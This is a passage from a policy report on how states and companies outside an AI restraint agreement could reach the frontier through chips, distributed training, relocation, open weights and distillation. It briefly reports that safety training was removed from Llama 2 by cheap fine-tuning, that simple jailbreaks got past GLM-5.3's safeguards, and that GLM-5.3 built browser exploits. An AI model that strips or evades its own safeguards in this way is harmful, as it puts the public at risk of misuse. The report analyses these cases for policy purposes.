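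Better algorithms would also make old chips more useful. With losses of 9 percent a year, an outsider would have 75 percent of its chips left after three years. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, those remaining chips could do about 160 times as much as the full stock could at the start. Signatories therefore could not rely on the chips wearing out and would still need to find them.

### Training across many sites

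Training normally requires thousands of chips in one place, because they exchange updates after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, each update is about 20 gigabytes. Sending one over a one-gigabit internet connection takes 160 seconds, far longer than the step itself.

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. With 500 steps between exchanges, the 160 seconds of communication averages about a third of a second per step. In their experiments, a model trained this way on eight groups of chips performed as well as one trained on chips that exchanged updates constantly. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on chips spread over three continents. The run used about 6×10^22 FLOP, less than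 a thousandth of 10^26, so it doesn't prove that the method would work at the frontier.

With this approach, each site has to hold a full copy of the model. A model with a trillion parameters typically needs about 16 terabytes of memory during training, which is the combined memory of 200 H100s. A site of that size would be well below the new American threshold for rented compute. A Chinese company could in theory rent 760 H100s at each of 39 data centers and have enough compute for the 10^26 FLOP run. The American rule partly addresses this by counting linked data centers together, but it applies only if the exporter knows how the chips will be used. Thirty-nine separate providers might not know that they have the same customer.

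Training a model across many sites makes scattered chips more useful and large projects easier to hide, but it doesn't increase the supply of chips. It therefore weakens rules that apply only to large data centers much more than it weakens limits on chip production and sales.

### Do controls delay rivals or make them self-sufficient?

McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations) argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the United States should keep its controls. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, took the opposite view, calling it a disservice to the United States to give up the Chinese market (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

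The strongest evidence that the controls delay China is that it is short of what they restrict. SMIC lacks EUV machines, and Huawei doesn't have enough memory for its chips. DeepSeek lost time in a failed attempt to train on Huawei's chips, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia's when they can get them. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

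The argument that China can become self-sufficient in AI chips rests on Huawei's growth. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, as Chinese companies look for alternatives to Nvidia. The analyst firm Futurum calculates in *Escape Velocity* that this revenue grew almost fourteenfold between the third quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2025, to $4.73 billion. The firm expects China to stop depending on foreign suppliers of AI processors in 2027 or 2028. Controls may also improve Huawei's software, because developers with no alternative find its faults and help fix them.

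The revenue figures are inconsistent. $4.73 billion a quarter would come to almost $19 billion a year, well above what Huawei reportedly expects for 2026. Much of the growth also depended on foreign parts. Huawei's leading chip in 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, so its sales that year are weak evidence of what China can make alone.

It is also unclear how much of China's drive for self-sufficiency the controls have caused. After the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to resume in July 2025, the Chinese government restricted imports of it. Evidently it was willing to give up American chips to protect its own industry, and it might have done so without the controls. Denying China finished chips probably increases demand for Huawei's chips, but denying it lithography machines and memory limits how many Huawei can make. Selling China finished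 chips while withholding the machines and memory could therefore slow self-sufficiency more than withholding all three.

That policy would have a drawback for an agreement on restraint, because chips already sold to China would be hard to recover if it later refused to join. A ban on both would leave China with fewer chips in the short run but give it a stronger reason to build its own supply. If Futurum is right, that supply could be independent within two years. By Epoch AI's estimates, suppliers could still considerably limit the number and quality of China's chips until at least 2030, but they could not prevent China from training a model at today's frontier.

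## Which states besides the United States and China could reach the frontier?

No third state has China's combination of chip production and capable AI companies. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The best model from any other country, made by the French company Mistral, is probably more than a year behind. At the current pace, no third state is likely to catch up soon. But a leading company or its researchers could move to a state that already has the chips, and a pause by the leaders would give several states time to reach the frontier themselves.

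### The price of a third frontier

To build frontier AI, a state needs chips or a secure source of them, electricity, capital, researchers, a capable developer, and a government willing to spend for years before it sees results. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates what this would cost a group of democracies that wanted to match the American leaders:

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
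| 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips and the data centers to hold them | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to limit public opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Computing power to use until the data centers open | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |

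The total is about $500 billion. Leicht warns that the chip figures could be far off but thinks their order of magnitude is right. If all went well, the project might deploy a frontier model within two years of starting. Leicht doesn't expect any government to pay for it.

Europe's actual plans are much smaller. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that in July the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", or large AI data centers. The Commission hopes to combine up to €10 billion of public money with at least €20 billion from investors. At Leicht's prices, €30 billion would pay for about 360,000 chips, an eighth of what the project would need. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on data centers and other capital in 2026 alone.

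### Ten candidates

Mistral released the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026. The company trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centers (Maier, 2026, *Le Chonk on the Scales*). Mistral says the model competes with the strongest open models in the world. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that the tests ranked it as the best model from outside the United States and China, but behind open models from four Chinese companies. It scores 26 on the current Intelligence Index, 6 points below DeepSeek and Zhipu (Artificial Analysis, *Mistral*). If those two are within a year of the leaders, Mistral is probably a little more than a year behind.

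South Korea has the next-best record, with eight notable AI models in 2025 compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to South Korean science ministry figures cited by Brookings. Japan is putting its effort into Noetra, a project with 44 corporate and institutional investors that plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips. That is seven times as many chips as Mistral used, but Noetra is building models for robots and factories, so it may never try to match the leaders' general-purpose systems.

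Britain has some of the world's best AI researchers, but many of them work for Google DeepMind, which belongs to an American company. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and electricity but few researchers of their own.

The distances in the next table are judgments. They start from Mistral's position, because no model from the other nine states ranked above Mistral's in October.

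| State | Leading home-built models | Distance from the frontier | Chips | Main shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and the EU | Mistral Large 4 | A little over a year | 3,800 used for Large 4; gigafactories planned | Capital |
| South Korea | K-EXAONE (LG), A.X (SK Telecom) | More than a year | Over 260,000 promised by Nvidia in 2025 | Capital |
| Japan | PLaMo (Preferred Networks) | More than a year | 27,500 planned for Noetra | An experienced developer |
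| United Kingdom | None comparable under British ownership | Not applicable | 5,448 in Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer | A developer of its own |
| UAE | Falcon, K2 Think (state-funded institutes) | More than a year | 5-gigawatt campus planned | Researchers |
| India | Sarvam's models | More than a year | About 38,000, spread among several providers | Capital |
| Canada | Command (Cohere) | More than a year | Small public clusters | Capital |
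| Russia | GigaChat (Sber) | More than a year | No legal supply of American chips since 2022 | Chips |
| Israel | Jamba (AI21 Labs) | Probably two years or more | One cluster of about 4,000 | Capital and electricity |
| Saudi Arabia | ALLaM (Humain) | Probably two years or more | American approval for up to 35,000 in 2025 | Researchers |

None of the ten states could plausibly keep up with the leading American developers on its own. France comes closest, but Brookings notes that the French company Mistral increasingly relies on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers.

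### Building together

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Paris Peace Forum, 2025) is more optimistic about a joint effort, arguing that middle powers could build competitive frontier models if they pooled their computing power, data and researchers. A few companies have begun to combine across borders. *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) describes a deal between Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha as part of a wider search for alternatives to American and Chinese technology.

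A member of such a project, like a party to an agreement to restrain AI, might do better by leaving. Leicht thinks the likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea would probably hesitate, because they depend on the United States for their security. The United States could also tempt members away one at a time, for example by offering Britain large data centers and an exemption from export controls. Leicht therefore suggests that members commit most of their money and infrastructure in advance, in a form they can't take back.

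The project would also need millions of American chips. If the United States refused to sell those chips, the project's members could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, but this would use up much of their bargaining power in a single dispute.

Many analysts think middle powers shouldn't try to reach the frontier. Forethought, a research group, advises them against developing frontier AI because catching up with the United States looks too hard. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that Britain and Canada will not win a race for ever larger models and should concentrate on using AI well. Leicht's earlier essay, *Import Imperatives*, also recommends importing American systems, and Leicht presents the $500 billion project as a last resort in case American supply becomes too unreliable.

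A joint project matters for restraint even if it is unlikely. If the United States and China agreed to pause and the project continued, it would be a much stronger holdout than any of its members alone.

### Moving a company

A state can also host a foreign company's data centers or staff. This route requires the least from the state, which has to provide only land, electricity and permission. It also creates the most direct opportunity for free riding. A company that faced limits at home could continue its work in a state outside the agreement, much as shipowners register their vessels in countries with lenient rules. The host would immediately gain a developer that might otherwise have taken it years to build.

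Most of what makes an AI company capable is easy to move. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes and fit on one portable drive. Leicht's project would employ about 150 senior researchers and 3,000 other technical staff, few enough to move to a single city.

Data centers can't move, but some are already abroad. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) shows a model of one under construction in Abu Dhabi for Stargate, the data center program led by OpenAI. The plan is for one gigawatt, starting with 200 megawatts, on a campus that could eventually reach five gigawatts. Leicht's figures imply about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, so the first 200 megawatts could power about 110,000 chips. If each is two and a half times as fast as an H100, they could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about eleven days. The full campus would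 have almost all the capacity Leicht thinks a new frontier developer needs.

Researchers could also leave without their company. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, Stanford HAI reports, and Switzerland and Singapore now have the most of them per resident. Neither country is among the ten candidates, but either could attract researchers who wanted to keep working during a pause. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, has had offices in California and Tel Aviv since it began in 2024.

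Recruits bring knowledge of their former employer's methods, which Leicht calls a somewhat legal form of industrial espionage. Recruiting for this purpose is becoming less effective as companies share less information internally. But a pause could make it cheaper. Leicht budgets at least $10 billion to compensate researchers for the company shares they would give up by leaving, and those shares would presumably be worth less if the companies had to stop advancing.

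The home government can make moving difficult. It can treat the transfer of model weights as an export and forbid it. In June 2026 the United States used its export powers to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's best models, which took them off the market entirely because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time. Since 2022 the United States has also restricted its citizens and permanent residents from helping China make advanced chips, wherever they work. A similar rule for AI would cover American researchers who moved abroad, but not foreign citizens who had left the United States for good, and many researchers at American companies are foreign citizens.

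A company that moved would also risk losing its customers, since the members of an agreement could ban its products. A ban would probably ruin a company that sells mainly to Americans. A breakaway group of researchers backed by a wealthy government has less to lose, so it seems more likely to move.

### Who controls a hosted data center

A state with a large data center on its territory may have little say over how anyone uses the chips. The company that operates the chips holds the passwords and encryption keys and can shut the chips down from abroad. If the operator is American and the United States has signed an agreement, the US government can order it to stop, whether or not the host has signed. Owning the chips doesn't fully remove American control. Brookings points out that Noetra's cluster will remain exposed to American law because it uses Nvidia's chips. The Emirates' two favored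 AI companies would also come under American law if they met the condition that they become American.

The host controls the building, the electricity and the border, so it could seize the chips. It would then have to find engineers to restart them, and it could expect no more chips, spare parts or software support from American companies. That would deter a government that wanted a long-term AI industry, but one that believed a single powerful system would make it secure might accept losing that support, because the seized chips could last for years and a frontier training run takes only weeks or months.

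Legal control works better against a host state that wants to profit from a relocated company than against one that wants the technology for itself. If an agreement allowed large computing clusters in non-signatory states, its signatories would have to trust those states not to seize them.

### If the frontier stopped moving

Under a pause, the $500 billion estimate would no longer apply, because most of that money goes toward keeping up with leaders who are still advancing. A state would need only enough computing power to reach a fixed level of capability, and better algorithms would lower that amount every year.

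At the speed assumed for the Abu Dhabi chips, the 3,800 chips that Mistral used would need about ten months for a run of 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms became six times as efficient over a year, the same chips could achieve the same result in seven weeks. Britain's Isambard-AI, which has slower chips, would need almost a year and a half without that improvement and three months with it. Noetra's planned cluster could finish in about six weeks with current algorithms. The EU's gigafactory money might buy 360,000 chips, which are far too few to keep up with the American companies but could support about thirty such runs at once.

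The ranking would then depend less on money and chips and more on experience and political will. France would probably reach the frontier first, because Mistral already trains large models from scratch. South Korea would probably be next. The Gulf states could get the chips but would have to hire most of the people they need from abroad.

Russia would rise furthest on the list. Sanctions seriously hinder a state that needs a hundred thousand chips, but much less so one that needs only a few hundred. Washington would also find the Russian government harder to pressure than any other on the list. A six-month pause would hardly change the number of capable states, while a three-year pause could add half a dozen.

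A pause would also make imitation more attractive. Leicht dismisses the "fast follower", a national company that stays a few months behind the frontier, because second place is worth little if the leader's advantage is decisive. But if the leaders paused, a follower that continued would catch up. The danger is that a state outside the agreement could then overtake them. Catching up would not in itself create a new kind of danger, since systems of that ability would already exist.

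### Would they follow their suppliers?

The opposing view is that these states aren't independent competitors, because they depend on American or Chinese suppliers and would go along with whatever those suppliers agreed. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from a United Nations scientific panel that leave all states other than the United States and China with a combined share of only about 10 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

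Chatham House describes a strategy in which a state commits fully to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access. The United States appears to want such commitments. It leads Pax Silica, a group formed to secure supplies of chips and minerals. The group's 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. Brookings discusses a draft letter in which the State Department would tell partners they cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Brookings also thinks Washington might respond to an independent project by attaching conditions to chip licenses or cloud contracts, or by using its military alliances.

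If this view is right, a deal between the United States and China would bring in most of the other capable states. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues follows similar reasoning. It gives both countries the first seats on its governing council and adds other states if they have significant power or special leverage over AI.

The argument is strongest for Japan, South Korea, Britain and Canada, which rely on the United States for both chips and defense. It is weaker for India and the Gulf states, which deal with both superpowers, and weakest for Russia. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members, so smaller states can evidently join both American and Chinese groups. Loyalty to the United States would also give its allies a reason to stay out of an agreement that it refused to sign.

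Dependence can also drive states to seek alternatives. Leicht wrote the $500 billion plan in response to the sudden withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral is marketing Large 4 to businesses that fear losing access to closed AI.

### What they have signed and proposed

On November 9, 2026, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, also lists Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Four of the ten candidates have therefore signed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere have also signed, but Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI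 have not.

The developers promise to build in ways to shut down the models they control, including during training, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers, and both groups promise to share warnings about serious incidents. None of these promises limits how fast anyone develops AI, although a pause would require the ability to stop a training run. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. The Emirates is on neither list, but The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reports that it signed a separate French declaration on AI and children.

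Britain wants a broader agreement. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Andy Burnham's proposal for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to negotiate when it chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. It has four parts:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
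- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham worries most that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. This is also a common argument for a pause, but the four parts contain no limit on development. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is prioritising the international agreement over an AI law of its own.

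The G20 is a promising place to negotiate because it includes the United States, China and eight of the ten candidates. It leaves out Israel and the United Arab Emirates, and the Emirates may be the most likely host for a company that wants to escape an agreement.

Others have proposed that middle powers start a binding agreement against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without waiting for the United States or China. In one version, the agreement would take effect once its members had 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. Members would then put economic pressure on countries that had not joined. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada together have about 28 percent of output but only 9 percent of the population. They would need India, or a group such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, to reach the population threshold.

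The members' population would give the agreement legitimacy, but most of its power over the United States and China would come from the few members that supply chipmaking machines and memory. Brookings advises those states not to use their position to apply pressure, because doing so would invite a confrontation. Leicht doubts that Japan and South Korea would join even a project to build AI independently, and stopping Americans from building it would require them to risk their security ties with the United States.

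## What do open-weight models and distillation give to outsiders?

A state outside an agreement would need thousands of chips and an experienced team to train a frontier model, but it can download one in a few hours if the developer has published the weights. It can also pay to question a leading developer's model and train its own on the answers, a method called distillation. Neither route requires it to host a foreign company or smuggle chips. The strongest open-weight models come from China and trail the best closed ones by between two and ten months, depending on the measure.

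### Publication is permanent

A company that sells access to a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can turn away a customer, fix a flaw or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can delete only its own copy, and the copies other people have downloaded keep working.

Publishing a model's weights also makes them available to every non-signatory at once, including groups that no negotiator has heard of. The members of an agreement could refuse to sell chips to one holdout, but they can't publish weights for everyone except that holdout.

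Outsiders need little hardware to run an open-weight model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to four bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up 1.4 terabytes and downloads in about three hours over a one-gigabit connection. Eighteen H100 chips have enough memory to hold it. Three standard servers with eight chips each would leave some memory for running it, and would cost $48 an hour at a rental price of $2 per chip. Training a 10^26 FLOP model within 100 days takes about 29,000 chips, more than a thousand times as many.

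Anyone who has a model's weights can change them. In 2023 researchers undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 model by briefly training it on examples of the behavior they wanted, using a single chip and less than $200. Often an attacker doesn't need to retrain the model at all. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu released in August. Simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same tricks failed against protected Claude models, although Anthropic was comparing its own models with a competitor's.

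With open weights and distillation, the risk of misuse depends on how many groups can run a dangerous model, not on how many can train a frontier model. If a thousand groups can run one and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 percent.

### What the download leaves out

Open weights give outsiders the finished model but little information about how the developer made it. Lambert distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, which also come with the training data and code. Hardly any leading developers release those. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

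An outsider also doesn't get the developer's failed experiments, its practice tasks for reinforcement learning or its chips. Chinese developers describe many of their methods in technical reports, but it would still take a lot of work to build a working training system from those descriptions.

Moonshot appears to have built its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the same base as Kimi K3 and improved it mainly through additional reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Kimi K3's weights were already public, so in principle anyone could have attempted the same step, but they would have needed Moonshot's tasks, its training software and a lot of computing power.

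Open weights give an outsider the capabilities of the published model but no more. That is enough for an outsider that wants to use a dangerous capability the model already has. One that wants to overtake the signatories still has to do its own research, though it can skip the most expensive stage of training.

### How far behind are they?

From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This method is lenient because it counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5 percent of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months.

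By Raschka's count, which uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days on December 3. The lag of the best open model grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so lags measured at release are smaller than averages over time.

Both measures probably understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compares nine public tests with eight private ones. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Epoch acknowledges the same problem.

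Governments have looked most closely at the models' hacking ability. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in June, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but was significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a separate index by Epoch.

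| What the measure covers | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Progress Index (Raschka) | 64 days in early November, 93 in early December |
| Epoch's general index | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Public tests (LessWrong) | 4–6 months |
| Private tests (LessWrong) | 8–10 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch's index) | 6–7 months |

It isn't clear whether the gap between open and closed models is narrowing. Mozilla estimates that the length of task an open model can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Epoch found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months in early 2026.

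A lag of a few months can still be useful. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. In September Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download by then, had similarly strong abilities. By restricting access, Anthropic had given the defenders a head start of about five months.

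A controlled test shows some of what an outsider could do after those five months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 used security patches that had not yet reached Firefox users to work out how to attack the flaws they fixed. It built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each.

### Trimming a model before release

According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot tried to limit this kind of harm by removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the weights. That lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent.

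For an open model, removing the material makes more sense than teaching the model to refuse. A user can easily train away a refusal, but has to find suitable data to teach a skill the model never properly learned. Removing the material had only a modest effect, however. Kimi K3 had scored 33 percent on the same test, so the trimmed model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement. Hacking draws on general programming ability, which Moonshot was trying to increase.

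Moonshot presumably made its model less useful to some customers, though no treaty required it to. This suggests that open-weight developers may accept some limits. But because the limit was voluntary, Moonshot's next model, or another company's, may not have it.

### Learning from a leader's answers

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the good answers and trains a weaker "student" model to imitate them. The developer doesn't get the teacher's weights, so this is different from stealing them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, gives an early example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them, which produced 10,750 examples in two languages. They then used these to further train an Alibaba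 model.

Distillation is attractive because a developer pays for a difficult answer once and can train on it repeatedly. At $25 per million tokens (the word fragments by which companies bill for text), ten billion tokens would cost $250,000.

DeepSeek showed how well distillation works when it released R1 in January 2025. It trained one model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning and another of the same size on R1's answers. The first solved 47 percent of the problems on a difficult mathematics exam, the second solved 73 percent, and R1 itself solved 80 percent. Distillation was also cheaper than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the existing level of ability might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

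A developer that relies on distillation needs someone else to make the advance first. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by more advanced companies.

### The allegations and China's answer

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint. ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes an April White House memo that made similar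 accusations and mentioned tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly hid their identity behind resellers called "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

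Some details of the agencies' account are doubtful. They say that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 by distilling American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek had released V3 and R1. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions, but not in the period the agencies give.

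In a July statement, China's Ministry of Commerce had already rejected the charge as lacking any evidence (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). It also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a common practice and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*). Beijing's reply did not address the allegations against individual companies (The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

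The two governments had also discussed the matter privately in Chengdu in July. AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

### How much of the gap does distillation close?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

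The quantities of data favor the second view, at least for the early stages of training. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 100 billion tokens of answers from American models would be less than 1 percent of that. The timing of Kimi K3's release also suggests that distillation played a limited role. The agencies say that Moonshot trained it on data from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic released Fable 5 only about five weeks before Kimi K3, and the US government kept Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days of that time. Moonshot could hardly have built a model from that data in so little time, though it could have refined a nearly finished one.

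A small amount of data can still matter a lot, as the examples from DeepSeek and Shanghai show. Epoch AI's estimates are consistent with a large effect. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's index, close to the 150 that GPT-5 had scored in August 2025, with about an eleventh of the training compute. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, five and a half months of ordinary progress would explain a factor of about 2.3, leaving a factor of about five unexplained. Distillation could account for some of it, but so could good engineering, training aimed at public tests, or an error in Epoch's compute figure for GPT-5, which Epoch labels speculative.

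Distillation probably matters most for turning a capable base model into a useful one, and it probably shortens the lag by months. The available evidence does not show that Chinese developers would stop advancing without it.

### If the leaders held back

This disagreement matters for restraint because if followers depend on answers from the leaders' models, a pause by the leaders would slow them too; otherwise, it would let them catch up and overtake.

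Suppose that a follower is three months behind when the leaders pause for a year. The result depends on how fast it can advance without new models to imitate, compared with the leaders' pace before the pause:

| Follower's own pace | Time to catch up | Position after a year |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the leaders' | 3 months | 9 months ahead |
| Half | 6 months | 3 months ahead |
| A quarter | 12 months | Level |
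| Zero | Never | Still behind |

Even the most dependent follower would catch up somewhat, because it could keep learning from the models the leaders had already released, but it couldn't overtake the leaders that way.

Followers' dependence on the leaders helps more if the leaders slow down instead of stopping. Suppose the leaders advance at half their former pace. A follower that can manage only that half pace by itself never catches up, but one that can match the leaders' former pace closes the three-month gap in six months. This supports the kind of pacing Amodei proposes, provided the followers are that dependent. Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that Moonshot, at least, can make considerable progress through its own reinforcement learning.

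The leaders could also make their models harder to copy. The security agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Releasing the best models only to trusted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, would keep followers from distilling those models at all, but it would greatly reduce sales.

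None of these measures works against open weights. Anyone who has downloaded a model can query it as much as their chips allow, and there is no account to block. Smaller outsiders could therefore distill Moonshot's or Zhipu's models after the American companies had cut them off. The progress of these smaller outsiders during a pause would depend on whether Moonshot and Zhipu also paused.

### Openness, and who would have to join

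Supporters of open models value them partly because nobody can take them back. No government could withdraw a downloaded model the way the United States withdrew Anthropic's in June. Openness also spreads the benefits of AI to people whom large companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava diseases on a phone without a signal.

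Outside researchers can study an open model without its developer's permission, and defenders can use it as freely as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions.

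Open models also limit the power of the few companies that own the strongest closed ones. This has won open models support even among Chinese developers' American competitors. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese models. China's commerce ministry says that nearly 200 American start-ups asked their government not to cut off access, and Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban this summer and decided against it.

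The argument for covering open-weight developers is strongest where attackers can act faster than defenders. Henry Papadatos, who heads the safety group SaferAI, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Lambert (2026) is less alarmed. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* describes October's wave of critical vulnerabilities as the point when AI's cyber risks started to materialize, but presents the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. Better defense may well be enough for software, which companies can patch, but it would do little against a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that escapes human control.

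An agreement that left out open-weight developers would also undermine itself. If the signatories stopped at a certain capability level and an outsider then published a model at that level, every other outsider would reach it the same day. A signatory could do the same damage by publishing a model it had trained within the agreement's limits. The agreement would therefore need rules on both training and publication. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly doesn't cover open ones.

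Such a rule could leave most open models alone. The Māori speech models and the cassava app are far below the frontier, as are most of the models that researchers study. States that joined could receive open models from below the limit as a reward, which would weaken their reasons for building their own. The concern about concentrated power is harder to answer, because the companies with the strongest closed models would keep them.

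Such a rule would have to cover only a few publishers. The US government has jurisdiction over Amazon, whose weights trail the frontier by about six months, and the Chinese government has jurisdiction over Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek. An agreement between the two governments could bind all four companies. If China stayed out, its companies could keep releasing models worldwide that are a few months behind the American ones, and during a long American pause those models would become the best available.

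## Could an outsider reach the frontier by stealing model weights?

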